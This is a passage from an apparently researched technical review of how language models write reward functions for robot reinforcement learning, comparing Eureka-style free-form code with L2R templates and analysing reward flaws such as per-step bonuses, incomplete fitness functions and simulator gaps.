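Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came from Isaac Gym, and the other 20 require a pair of robot hands. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

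The 83% appears to include ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which the paper describes Eureka as equal to the human reward or better. The 52% comes from Eureka's average score of 1.52 on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the fitness function alone and 1 is the result of training on the human reward. It does not mean a 52% higher success rate. The researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging so that a few extreme results, such as the 11.98 for one cabinet-opening reward, would not dominate.

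The comparison also sets the best of 400 candidates against a single reward per task from human experts, who had not run such a search. However, the RL settings had been tuned for the human rewards. The results are good evidence that a large search over GPT-4's programs can match or beat published human rewards when the simulator is fast and success is easy to measure, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert would.

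The first attempts were worse than the human rewards on average, but later rounds closed the gap. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than 32 first attempts, so the improvement didn't come only from trying more candidates.

Eureka can also start from a reward function written by a human. In a task of pouring from a kettle into a bucket, the human-written reward led to success in 11% of attempts. One round of revision raised this to 91%.

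Eureka's best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. A hand trained directly on the spinning task never completed a full cycle. Ma and colleagues first used a Eureka reward to train the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained it further on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. After this, the hand completed many cycles in a row.

### Who decides what counts as good performance?

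All of these experiments used human-written fitness functions that came with the benchmarks. For the running humanoid, fitness is progress toward a distant target, and for the cabinet, it is whether the drawer is more than 0.39 open. Neither measures how smoothly or gently the robot moves, so the search does not select for gentle policies over violent ones.

In one of the two-handed tasks, the fitness function contradicts the task description. The task is named for closing a door, but the benchmark's description, which Eureka passes to GPT-4 unchanged, requires "a closed door to be opened". The fitness function counts an attempt as a success if the door ends up closed, so a reward program that trained the robot to open the door would score lower than one that ignored the description and trained it to close the door.

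Other systems have kept this arrangement. For example, *STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar cycle to sprinting humanoids and also ranked the candidates with a predefined fitness function.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, consider it a serious limitation that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance on its own. If no good measure of success exists, writing one may be as hard as writing the reward.

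In LEARN-Opt, language models also write the measure. The user describes the robot and the goal in ordinary language. One model reasons about what the desired behavior would look like in the recorded data and proposes a way to measure it. Another model turns the proposal into code that scores and ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this to create three separate evaluators, each with its own measure, and selects the candidate with the most votes in each round.

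Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, using a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, and ten searches per task. They scored the final rewards with measures they wrote, which Eureka could use during its search and LEARN-Opt could not. The best reward from LEARN-Opt's ten searches beat the simulator's default reward on three tasks, including opening a cabinet, where Eureka failed almost completely. Eureka was slightly ahead on the other two, but the difference was within the margin of error for most comparisons.

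The average search was much less successful, and in both systems it did worse than the default reward on all five tasks. This weakens the case for LEARN-Opt in particular, because the researchers used their own measures to find the best of the ten searches, and a user without such a measure would not know which search to trust. The experiment still suggests that models can write measures that guide a search about as well as human ones, at least on simple tasks with clear goals.

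### Judging the robot from video

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Lee, Subramanian and colleagues replace the fitness function with a model that watches the robot. They argue that purely numerical reports leave out important differences. For example, a humanoid that throws a package to its destination may get the same score as one that pushes it there.

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5, which can interpret images as well as text. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs with terms for each subtask. Once the policies are trained, it uses videos of each one to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. RDA selects the program with the highest average score in each round, and GPT-5 then revises both the subtasks and the code.

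In one test, the instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package. RDA's early policy pushed it, but by leaning on it with the torso. GPT-5 gave a score of 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the package, with the comment that hand contact was weak.

It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If either hand is off the box, that value is zero, and so is the reward for progress. Adding a bonus for hand contact instead would have let the robot keep collecting reward for pushing with its torso.

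Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same model, instructions and computing budget. They measured the success rate and alignment, which is how closely the behavior matched the instruction, scored from 0 to 1.

| | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks: alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: success rate | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
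| 4 humanoid tasks: success rate | 0.42 | slightly higher than RDA | 0.08 |

Video analysis added little on the tabletop tasks but helped on the longer humanoid tasks, where there are more ways to reach the goal improperly. In a separate test on two tasks, adding video analysis to the Eureka cycle raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so the improvement comes mostly from the video rather than the division into subtasks.

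The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4.1, rather than people, rated the alignment. RDA optimizes for one OpenAI model's judgments, and another OpenAI model grades the result. If both miss the same fault, such as a dangerous amount of force that doesn't show on video, the score won't reflect it.

RDA also did poorly when the reward for an early subtask interfered with a later subtask. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.

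### Remembering the best rewards

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a problem in Eureka's search. Eureka bases each round on the best program from the previous round, so if a whole round turns out badly, the next one starts from a bad program, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Eureka saves the best program overall for its final answer but does not go back to it during the search.

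R²E keeps a pool of the five best programs found so far, and three versions of the prompt draw on it. The "Explorer" prompt calls for unfamiliar kinds of reward. The "Guardian" prompt calls for small, stabilizing changes to the current best program, such as rescaling a term. The "Evolver" prompt calls for a combination of two good programs. In the second round, 12 of the 16 candidates come from the Explorer prompt. By the fifth round, the Explorer prompt produces none and the other two produce eight each.

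Chang and colleagues tested R²E on 14 tasks, using Qwen3-Max for every system. On six Isaac Gym tasks, R²E averaged 2.49 on a scale where the human reward scores 1, compared with 1.46 for Eureka. This time the task scores had no upper limit, and one task accounts for most of the gap. On the cabinet-opening task, the human reward succeeded about 12% of the time, Eureka's 38% and R²E's 100%, which gives R²E a score of 8.1. Without that task, the averages would be about 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka. R²E still beat Eureka on all six tasks, and it had the highest success rate on each of the eight two-handed tasks.

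The same experiments show that newer models still need the search. After one round of 16 candidates, the best reward for a running four-legged robot led to a speed score of 4.83, compared with 6.33 for the human reward. A three-round search reached 5.76, and a five-round search reached 7.26, surpassing the human reward. R²E also still depends on people to define success, since it ranks the programs in its pool by the benchmark's measure.

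## Which behaviors can each form express?

Free-form code can express every reward that a template can, as long as both can use the same measured quantities. A language model could reproduce any L2R reward by writing the template's formula as code with the numbers filled in.

The reverse is not true. Suppose a robot dog should stand either on all fours, with its torso at 0.30 meters, or upright at 0.65 meters, but should never crouch in between. A program can reward closeness to whichever height is nearer:

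R = −min((h − 0.30)², (h − 0.65)²)

A reward that favors either of two heights has two peaks. L2R's height term, −w(h − ψ)², has a single peak at ψ whatever numbers the language model chooses, so the model would have to pick one of the two heights for the robot.

In Eureka, GPT-4 may use only the variables in the simulator's observation code, while engineers writing a template can use anything in the simulator. A template could therefore include a term for the force on a patient's arm even if the observations leave it out, but Eureka's code could not.

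Engineers can also write complicated terms for a template. For example, the term that Yu and colleagues added for their real arm penalizes the gripper's speed only above a threshold, and favors an open gripper away from objects and a closed one near them. They could have added the two-height formula too, because a template excludes only the formulas that nobody wrote in advance.

A language model won't necessarily write every reward that it could. Xie and colleagues' prompt recommended stages, but GPT-4 rarely wrote them without a worked example. In *Text2Touch* (2025), language models wrote rewards for a robot hand that rotates objects in its grasp. The human-written reward used 66 variables. The generated rewards used about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines of code, but still produced more rotations.

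### What a planner needs from a cost function

The optimizer also has to find the behavior that a reward describes. In model-predictive control (MPC), the planner calculates the reward at every simulated step of every plan it considers. With 20 candidate plans of 100 steps each, it does 2,000 calculations per update, or 100,000 a second at 50 updates a second. Howell and colleagues point out that faster computation leads directly to better plans, because the planner can make more improvements in the same time. A reward made of a few squared differences takes almost no time to calculate, but a program that compares thousands of points on two surfaces could slow the planner considerably.

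The cost also has to change within the planning horizon, or the planner cannot use it to choose actions. Howell and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of all later costs at the end of the horizon, but someone has to produce that estimate.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can also give little weight to distant rewards, because most RL algorithms multiply future rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. On ManiSkill2, a benchmark of simulated tasks for robot arms, Xie and colleagues used a factor of 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the algorithm. At 0.85, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 4% of its value.

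Planners that use derivatives also need a smooth cost, which rules out many if-else statements. *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026) uses MuJoCo MPC for robots that brace themselves while reaching. It relies mainly on planners that try random variations rather than use derivatives, on the grounds that derivative-based methods need a more carefully specified contact model and may cope less well when that model is wrong.

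A smooth cost can still make terms depend on each other. MuJoCo MPC has an optional step, absent from L2R's formula, that converts the total cost l into (eᵏˡ − 1)/k, where k sets how the planner treats risk. With k = −1, this becomes 1 − e⁻ˡ. Suppose two terms each have a cost of 3. In a plain sum, meeting one target halves the total from 6 to 3. After the conversion, it lowers the total only from 0.998 to 0.950, so the robot gains little until it meets both targets. Engineers could therefore get some of the "both or nothing" effect from a template by changing one setting.

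### Stacking a cube and letting go

Tasks in which the hand has to approach an object and later leave it are harder to express as a weighted sum. One example is placing one cube on another, using L2R's distance terms with their default weight of 5. The hand starts at a rest position 30 centimeters from the cube to be moved, and that cube is 20 centimeters from its target position on top of the other.

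One possible reward has the targets "hand at the cube" and "cube in its place", which guide the robot through reaching and carrying. Once the cube is in place, however, the best behavior under this reward is to keep the hand at the cube forever, because moving the hand 30 centimeters away would lower the reward by 5 × 0.3², or 0.45, for as long as the hand stays away.

Changing the first target to "hand at its rest position" describes the finished task correctly, but no longer guides the robot to the cube. Standing still costs 5 × 0.2², or 0.2 per second. Reaching for the cube raises the cost before anything improves. If reaching, carrying and returning take one second each, the whole motion costs about 1.02, as much as standing still for five seconds. A planner with a shorter horizon would leave the cube where it is. (This assumes steady movement and a hand that stays about 30 centimeters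 from its rest position during the carry.)

A weighted sum of these terms can guide the hand to the cube or describe the finished state, but not both. A program can do both with one condition, rewarding the hand's closeness to the cube until the cube is in place and its distance from the cube afterward.

A template with a term for how far the gripper is open would also help. The robot could then meet all its targets at the end, with the cube in place, the hand beside it and the gripper open. A low weight on that term would let the robot close the gripper to carry the cube. L2R's functions for the arm include no such term.

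Conditions can cause their own problems, as in the Text2Reward code for this task. In GPT-4's first program, the reward fell from about 3 per step to 1 when the robot let go of the cube, then rose to 5 once the cube came to rest. If the robot keeps collecting 5 per step from then on, letting go gives a higher discounted return than holding on only if the cube settles within four steps at a discount factor of 0.85, or within 13 steps at 0.95.

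After the user's first comment, GPT-4 added a penalty of 3 for holding the cube within 2.5 centimeters of the target. Within that distance, letting go increases the reward at every step. But holding the cube 3 centimeters away still gives a reward of about 2.85, so the robot loses almost all of its reward if it carries the cube a few millimeters closer. This drop may explain why the new policy still sometimes failed, but Xie and colleagues do not report the cause.

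### Rewards that change over time

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that L2R's rewards cannot change partway through a task. This limitation comes from the template, not the planner. Howell and colleagues note that engineers can include time among the state variables, and L2R's template does something similar when it gives a foot a stepping rhythm. The language model can set the size and frequency of that rhythm, but it cannot make another target, such as torso height, change with time.

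A planner can also work with stages written by a language model. In CoRAL, by Cicek and colleagues, the model can write a separate cost function for each stage of a task and the conditions for moving to the next. The planner updates the robot's movement ten times a second, while the language model can revise the cost function about once a second. The model can also correct its estimates of an object's weight and friction when an attempt fails, so the robot's success doesn't show how much the staged cost functions contributed.

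L2R users can create stages themselves by giving several commands, as in the dialogue about the apple and the drawer. GPT-4 wrote a new reward for each request:

| Request | Targets in the reward |
|---|---|
| Open the drawer | Palm at the drawer handle; drawer open |
| Put the apple inside and keep the drawer open | Palm at the apple; apple at the drawer's center; drawer open |
| Release the apple and move the hand away | Palm at its rest position |
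| Close the drawer | Palm at the drawer handle; drawer closed |

The request to release the apple solves the problem from the cube example. It swaps the target that kept the palm at the apple for one that draws the palm away. The user replaces the if-else statement by watching the robot and deciding when each step is complete.

L2R's prompt prevents the language model from sequencing rewards by itself, because it requires the code for the arm to contain exactly one call to the function that starts the movement. That function also takes a duration, so without the rule the model could presumably have written all four rewards in sequence, each running for a few seconds. The robot would then have switched rewards when the time ran out, even if the apple had fallen on the floor. To check whether the apple was in the drawer, the code would have needed a condition.

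### Objects that are more than a point

L2R's distance function takes the names of two objects and compares their positions, treating each object as a single point. This works for an apple but not for an office chair, whose center may be far from any surface a robot can push.

For a chair-pushing task, ManiSkill2 supplies a point cloud, which is a list of points on the chair's surface. GPT-4's reward code finds the distance from each part of the gripper to the nearest of these points. It also calculates the chair's tilt, because the chair must not fall over. An engineer could add both calculations to a template, but would have to foresee that a user might ask for them.

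### How templates compared with Eureka

Two research groups compared free-form code directly with templates modeled on L2R. Ma and colleagues used all 29 of their Eureka tasks. They wrote a template for each of the nine Isaac Gym tasks and one shared template for the 20 two-handed tasks. For each task, GPT-4 filled in the template 16 times per run, over five runs. They then trained policies on the template rewards and on Eureka's rewards, using the same RL algorithm and settings for both.

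The templates performed about as well as Eureka's free-form code on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or a ball on a table, but did much worse on robots with many joints. They also did worse than Eureka's first round, when both methods had produced 16 rewards per run, so Eureka's longer search doesn't explain the gap. Ma and colleagues conclude that the templates were not expressive enough.

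The shared template was plausibly too limited for the two-handed tasks. It had only three terms: bring two things together, move two things apart, and match two orientations. Its form included a line for how far to open a pair of scissors, but no function could set that angle. For pouring from a kettle, GPT-4 could only list six pairs of things that should be close together, such as the left palm and the bucket handle. The resulting policy succeeded in 7% of attempts. The human-written reward contained conditions but reached only 11%, so conditions alone were not enough.

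The template may have failed on the running humanoid for a different reason. GPT-4 set targets of 1.1 for torso height and 3.6 for speed, with a heading toward the goal. The resulting policy scored 0.0, no better than one trained on the fitness function alone. Each of the three terms is negative until the robot meets its target, so a robot that cannot yet run loses reward at every step. In one of Eureka's training logs for this humanoid, the average attempt length ranged from about 30 to 140 steps, which suggests that a fall ends the attempt. If so, the robot could lose less reward by falling quickly.

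The same reward would not have this flaw in MPC, because a planner compares plans of equal length. The problem would not arise in pole balancing either, because a balanced pole already meets the targets and incurs no penalty. The humanoid result may therefore come from using a cost function designed for a planner in RL, rather than from a limit on what templates can express.

Ma and colleagues argue that they gave the templates an advantage by reusing parts of the human rewards. But they weighted all the terms in a template equally, while Yu and colleagues had balanced the weights in L2R's template by hand. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult, because the result depends on how much work people put into the template.

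### How templates compared with Text2Reward

Xie and colleagues could apply their L2R baseline to only two ManiSkill2 tasks, where it did about as well as Text2Reward did when given no worked example. L2R could not handle the tasks that depended on point clouds. This shows that L2R's set of terms is too small for the benchmark, but not whether a larger set would be enough.

To test what a fixed template can express, Text2Reward took the expert-written reward for each of six tasks, deleted every if-else statement and summed the remaining terms. This version could still use point clouds. It matched the reward code that Text2Reward generated without a worked example on three easier tasks (lifting a cube, moving a cube to a position and turning on a faucet) but failed on the three harder ones.

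This is the most direct evidence that conditions matter, because the two expert versions share most of their terms. But deleting conditions can create conflicts that an engineer writing the reward as a sum would avoid. The expert reward for pushing a chair has one term for moving the chair toward its target and another, worth up to 2, for keeping it still. The second applies only near the target. Without that condition, the robot earns the full 2 from this term when the chair has not moved, but only about 0.1 when the chair is moving at 0.3 meters per second. If Xie and colleagues kept both terms, the robot had an incentive to keep the chair still instead of pushing it.

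GPT-4's rewards for the same chair-pushing task provide separate evidence. Without a worked example, GPT-4 wrote a weighted sum, which also failed. When given an example, it wrote a reward with stages, and the robot pushed the chair reliably. Conditions probably help on long tasks in RL, but these experiments may overstate how badly a carefully designed sum would do.

### What the comparisons leave open

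In both comparisons, the group that built the template baseline was also proposing the free-form alternative, so it had less reason to improve the template than the template's inventors would have had. Both groups also used RL, so their results provide little evidence about which form works better with MPC. The humanoid example suggests that RL needs more guidance from the reward than MPC does on some tasks.

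Neither comparison measured safety. Success rates don't show whether a robot pressed too hard or moved too fast, so the free-form rewards could have produced higher success rates but less safe behavior.

Both groups used GPT-4 from 2023, and no one appears to have repeated their experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. The Reward Design Agent and R²E, both from 2026, were tested against Eureka rather than a template.

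The closest recent evidence concerns programs that control a robot directly. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study, compared free-form Python with five structured formats, including behavior trees and lists of condition-action rules. The structured formats helped the weakest of the three models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 generally did better with free-form Python, and the structured formats limited Opus's performance when the task differed from the usual version.

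These formats are much less restrictive than L2R's template, since the language model can write any condition into a behavior tree but none into the template. Still, the results suggest that the best format depends on the model. If the same is true of rewards, better models would increase the advantage of free-form code because they would make fewer mistakes with it. They would also set better targets for a template, but they could not add a term it lacks.

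### Does pen spinning require free-form code?

Eureka's pen spinning is the most striking behavior from either approach, but it is weak evidence about which behaviors each form of reward can express, because the simulator divided the spin into separate targets. Ma and colleagues replaced the cube in an existing simulation with a pen and gave the hand one target orientation at a time. When the pen came close enough, the simulator set the next target.

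Both stages of training used the same reward program. The first stage used random targets, and the second used the sequence of targets that makes up a spin. Neither stage was enough alone, so success depended on doing them in this order.

The simulator also moved the task from one stage to the next, so the reward only had to bring the pen closer to the current target. The template that Ma and colleagues wrote for the same hand already had a term for matching an object's orientation to a target. That template might have been enough for pen spinning with the same two-part training, but they report no test of this.

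### How different are generated rewards from human ones?

Ma and colleagues also checked whether Eureka was just rewriting familiar rewards. They recorded the states robots passed through while training on Eureka's rewards, calculated both the Eureka reward and the human reward for each state, and measured the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

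On the Isaac Gym tasks, most Eureka rewards correlated weakly with the human rewards and led to better performance. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative. On a scale where the human reward scores 1, a reward for turning a cube in a robot hand scored 1.45 with a correlation of −0.26, and one for opening a cabinet scored 11.98 with a correlation of −0.30. *Text2Touch* also found low correlations between its generated rewards and the human one, and its generated rewards led to more rotations but shorter attempts.

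Two rewards can have a low correlation and still favor the same behavior. The cabinet reward includes exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. For openings spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the correlation between x and exp(20x) is only 0.75, even though both increase as the drawer opens. The difference in shape can still affect RL training, because it changes how much reward the robot gains from each extra centimeter.

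Ma and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a sign that Eureka can discover counterintuitive principles of reward design. The code for turning the cube suggests that GPT-4 made a mistake instead. It calculates a number q that is 1 or −1 when the cube has the right orientation and 0 when the cube is half a turn away. The code treats q as a distance, which should be small at the target, and rewards low values of the smaller of q and 1 − q.

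As a result, this part of the reward is 1 when q is 1, and also 1 when the cube is half a turn away. It peaks at 1.65 when q is −1, which is a correct orientation, so the hand could still learn the task. Another part of the program gives a fingertip its full score for being more than 10 centimeters from the cube, although a separate penalty partly offsets this. Mistakes like these could account for some of the negative correlation. A template with a tested orientation term would have prevented the first mistake, but it would also have excluded a reward that outperformed the human one.

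## How do robots come to exploit generated reward code?

A mistake in reward code doesn't always lead to bad behavior. One Eureka reward had a faulty orientation formula but still trained a hand to turn a cube better than the human-written reward did. A flaw does harm when the robot can collect more reward by exploiting it than by doing the task.

Harmful behavior can also appear when every line of the code works as intended. The search for a good reward relies on a fitness function and a simulator, and either can be wrong. Each cause shows up in a different place:

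| Cause | Reward collected | Fitness score in simulation | Where the problem appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the reward code | High | Low | In the fitness score |
| Fitness function that omits something | High | High | In how the robot moves |
| Simulator that differs from the world | High | High | On the real robot |

### Walking in circles

The most detailed evidence about flawed code comes mainly from grid worlds. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, write reward functions for 13 simulated tasks. Nine came from MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world puzzles. In one puzzle, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. On each step it can turn, move forward, pick something up or open a door.

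One generated reward added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the green square in about 5% of attempts.

The puzzle's own reward is small by comparison. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page gives it as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for reaching the square, and 0 for failing. The attempt ends at the square or at the step limit. According to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), the limit for this puzzle is 640 steps, and a direct route of 18 steps earns 0.9747. With the bonus for forward steps, the two behaviors compare as follows:

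- Finishing by the direct route earns 0.97 for the goal. At most 16 of the 18 steps can be forward moves, because one picks up the key and one opens the door. The bonus therefore adds at most 0.32, for a total of 1.29.
- Circling in the tightest possible loop takes four forward steps and four turns per lap. In 640 steps, the agent moves forward 320 times and earns 6.40.

Circling until time runs out earns about five times as much reward as reaching the goal. Even an agent that has learned to reach the goal earns more by delaying, because each step of delay lowers the goal reward by only 0.9/640, or about 0.0014, while each forward step adds 0.02.

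Wang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which narrows the gap by reducing the value of the direct route to at most 1.12 and that of the tightest loop to 1.00. A wider loop, with two forward steps for each turn, is still worth 1.34.

The order in which the agent discovers rewards probably matters too. The agent gets the bonus on its first forward step but has to complete the whole sequence correctly before it gets the goal reward. Agents trained on the goal reward alone succeeded only 2.3% of the time.

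A bonus that the agent can collect only once per attempt removes the incentive to loop. Potential-based shaping, a form of bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, also removes it, but the generated rewards did not use this form.

### Other flaws in the code

Wang and colleagues call the circling problem reward flooding, in which small rewards on every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. Another generated program for the same puzzle gave 0.01 per step for holding the key and 0.25 for opening the door, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door.

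The other common type of flaw is an error about how the simulator works. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for a left turn and 2 for a forward step, but the language model sometimes treated the numbers as directions of movement. The model also used information that the simulator was not guaranteed to provide. A program with the wrong action number can run without an error message and reward the wrong action.

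A rarer type is weak shaping, in which the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. Wang and colleagues derived these types by inspecting generated programs, so their list shows which mistakes recur but not how common each one is.

Misunderstandings of the simulator were also the easiest to prevent. When the prompt described every action and available variable, none of the programs the researchers trained on used an invalid action or undocumented variable.

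*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of RL for language models, argues that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. In the grid world, though, the size of the bonuses and whether the agent could earn them repeatedly mattered more than how many there were. A repaired program for DoorKey-8×8 kept separate bonuses for the key and the door, each available only once, and its agent succeeded 99% of the time.

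### Can a language model debug its own reward?

Wang and colleagues' system debugs a reward program by training an agent for 500 attempts and comparing its average reward with its success rate. If the reward is above 0.5 and success is below 20%, the system warns the language model about possible reward hacking. If the reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model then rewrites the program. After up to three revisions, a new agent trains on the final version for 3,000 attempts.

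On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate rose from 58.3% with a single generated reward to 97.6% with diagnosis and revision. A human-written reward reached 100%. In a separate test, the researchers trained agents on five generated rewards, five times each. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, so failures on this puzzle came mainly from the reward code rather than chance in training.

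But the revised programs also had the benefit of better instructions. The prompt for revisions listed common mistakes, which the prompt for the single attempt did not. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, in which the first attempt had the same list and a full description of the simulator. They included two larger models and a second puzzle, KeyCorridor:

| Language model | DoorKey-8×8: before and after revision | KeyCorridor: before and after revision |
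|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2%, 94.6% | 52.1%, 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1%, 99.9% | 84.2%, 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5%, 99.6% | 62.7%, 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten training runs per figure and large variation between runs, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Still, Haiku's first attempts on DoorKey-8×8 rose from 58.3% to 79.2% with the better prompt, which suggests much of the original gain came from warning the model in advance.

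A simpler search also did as well as diagnosis. It generated two rewards, picked the one with better results and revised it twice using only the scores. With the same number of model calls and training attempts, it reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis, but these differences were not significant either.

Warnings about reward hacking could lower success. In a small test with three runs per setting, turning them off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. An agent that is making progress can collect intermediate rewards long before it starts to succeed, and the rule that triggers the warning cannot distinguish it from one walking in circles.

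The problem was worse on two simulated running robots, which have no yes-or-no measure of success. The software recorded their success rate as zero while their reward was around 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms from the reward. A one-legged robot trained on the resulting reward scored 525, while one trained for just as long on the simulator's default reward scored 882. Replacing the rule with one that tracked changes in reward stopped the false alarms, but revising the reward still did not reliably improve performance.

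These results justify checking generated rewards for per-step bonuses, but they don't show how often such bonuses mislead robots. All 13 tasks were simulated, and Wang and colleagues used a single RL algorithm. Grid worlds also have clear events, such as picking up a key, that are easy to reward once. The diagnosis also depends on a good measure of success. If that measure misses a fault, the reward and the measured success rate can both be high, and the diagnosis won't detect the problem.

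### When the fitness function omits safety

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, a follow-up to Eureka by much of the same team, explain how an incomplete fitness function can lead a search toward unsafe rewards. In simulation, a robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. A reward that penalizes high torque discourages this, so a policy trained on it may score lower. If it does, Eureka's selection loop discards that reward and prompts the language model for variations on a less cautious one, even when none of the programs involved contains a mistake.

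Their experiment with a four-legged robot shows the effect. The task was to run forward at 2 meters per second, and the fitness score for each moment was

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

where v is the robot's forward speed. One search used only the task description. The other also used a safety instruction, which asked for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 meters, smooth leg movements and joints within their limits.

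In simulation, the robot reached 1.83 meters per second with the reward from the plain search and 1.70 with the reward from the search that included the safety instruction. If steady, these speeds would give fitness scores of 0.89 and 0.70, so a search that contained both rewards would keep the first. But the faster robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground.

The formulas show why the plain reward allowed this. It was

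R = exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 · |a − a′| − 0.25 · |ω|

where a and a′ are the current and previous actions and ω is the robot's rate of rotation. The terms discourage jerky actions and spinning, but a robot that drags its hip smoothly loses nothing.

The reward from the search with the safety instruction multiplied five quantities:

R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5 · |h − 0.34|) · exp(−5g) · J · exp(−0.1 · |a − a′|)

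Here h is torso height, g measures how far the torso tilts, and J is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. A torso 10 centimeters too low reduces the reward by 39% at any speed, and a joint past its limit reduces it to zero. In this case, the reward with more terms gave the robot fewer ways to exploit it.

L2R's template for a robot dog requires targets for torso height, pitch and roll in every request, so it would have included some of what the plain reward lacked, but it has no terms for joint limits or smooth actions. In DrEureka, people supplied the missing requirements in the prompt, and the language model turned them into code.

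Engineers could instead add safety terms after the search. Ma and colleagues advise against this because someone has to define each term by hand and too large a penalty can make the robot overly cautious. When the language model writes all the terms together, it can adjust their sizes relative to one another during the search.

Selection works against safety terms when careful movement lowers the fitness score, which does not happen in every task. In another DrEureka task, the robot dog had to balance on a yoga ball, and the fitness score measured how long it stayed on. GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth actions from 0.1 in an early program to 0.5 in the next and 1.0 in the final one. Between the first two of these programs, the average score during training rose from about 116 to 408, although other terms changed as well. Smooth movement plausibly helps a robot stay on a ball, so the safety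 term and the fitness function favored similar behavior.

### Comments on a running humanoid

Some requirements are hard to express in a fitness function. In the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues give the example of running with a stable gait. Their fitness function for the running humanoid measured only speed.

They tried replacing the automatic training report with comments from a person. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and the person described what was wrong in everyday language:

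1. One version made the humanoid alternate its legs, but with its torso very low. The person called this a "duck walk" and asked for upright running.
2. GPT-4 increased the reward for an upright torso and added a penalty for a low one. The humanoid then hopped forward on one foot.
3. GPT-4 added terms for using both legs equally and for avoiding fast rotation, but it dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked for it back.
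4. GPT-4 restored the penalty.

Each correction removed one unwanted gait, but the first still allowed another. The third comment also depended on information a video doesn't show, because the person had noticed that the program was missing a term.

Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had varying knowledge of RL and had not worked on the project. One video showed the humanoid trained with human comments, and the other showed the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, even though it ran a bit more slowly.

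The students' video comparisons are good evidence that the highest-scoring gait was not the one people wanted. They are weaker evidence about safety, because each student compared only one pair of videos, and a video doesn't show the forces on the joints. Students might also judge a robot differently from someone who works next to it.

The comments corrected the gait but not all of the code. The final program includes a penalty labeled as applying when both feet are off the ground, but it reads two observation entries that appear to hold joint forces, not foot contacts. It also sums the result across all the simulated robots and subtracts that total from each one's reward, so a robot's own feet have almost no effect on its penalty. This is the same type of misunderstanding that Wang and colleagues found in grid worlds. The robot's behavior still looked better, so the students' approval of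 the video does not show that the program was correct.

### From simulation to a real robot dog

A policy can score well on its fitness function in simulation and still fail on hardware, because the simulator models some of the physics incorrectly. For example, the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the real motors weaker. RL can worsen the effect of these differences by finding movements that work only under the simulator's exact conditions.

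Domain randomization is a common remedy that randomly varies physical properties such as friction, weight and motor strength during training. The policy has to work across all these conditions, so it is less likely to depend on one exact value. The designer has to decide which properties to vary and over what ranges.

DrEureka gives this job to GPT-4 as well. Ma and colleagues trained the policies entirely in simulation, with a target speed of 2 meters per second, and tested them on a 5-meter track with a Unitree Go1, a small commercial robot dog.

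| Training method | Speed on the real robot | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka reward, no domain randomization | 0.0 m/s | 0.0 m |
| Reward with safety instruction, no domain randomization | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Human-designed reward and physics ranges | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Full DrEureka, average of 16 sets of physics ranges | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| Full DrEureka, best of 16 sets | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

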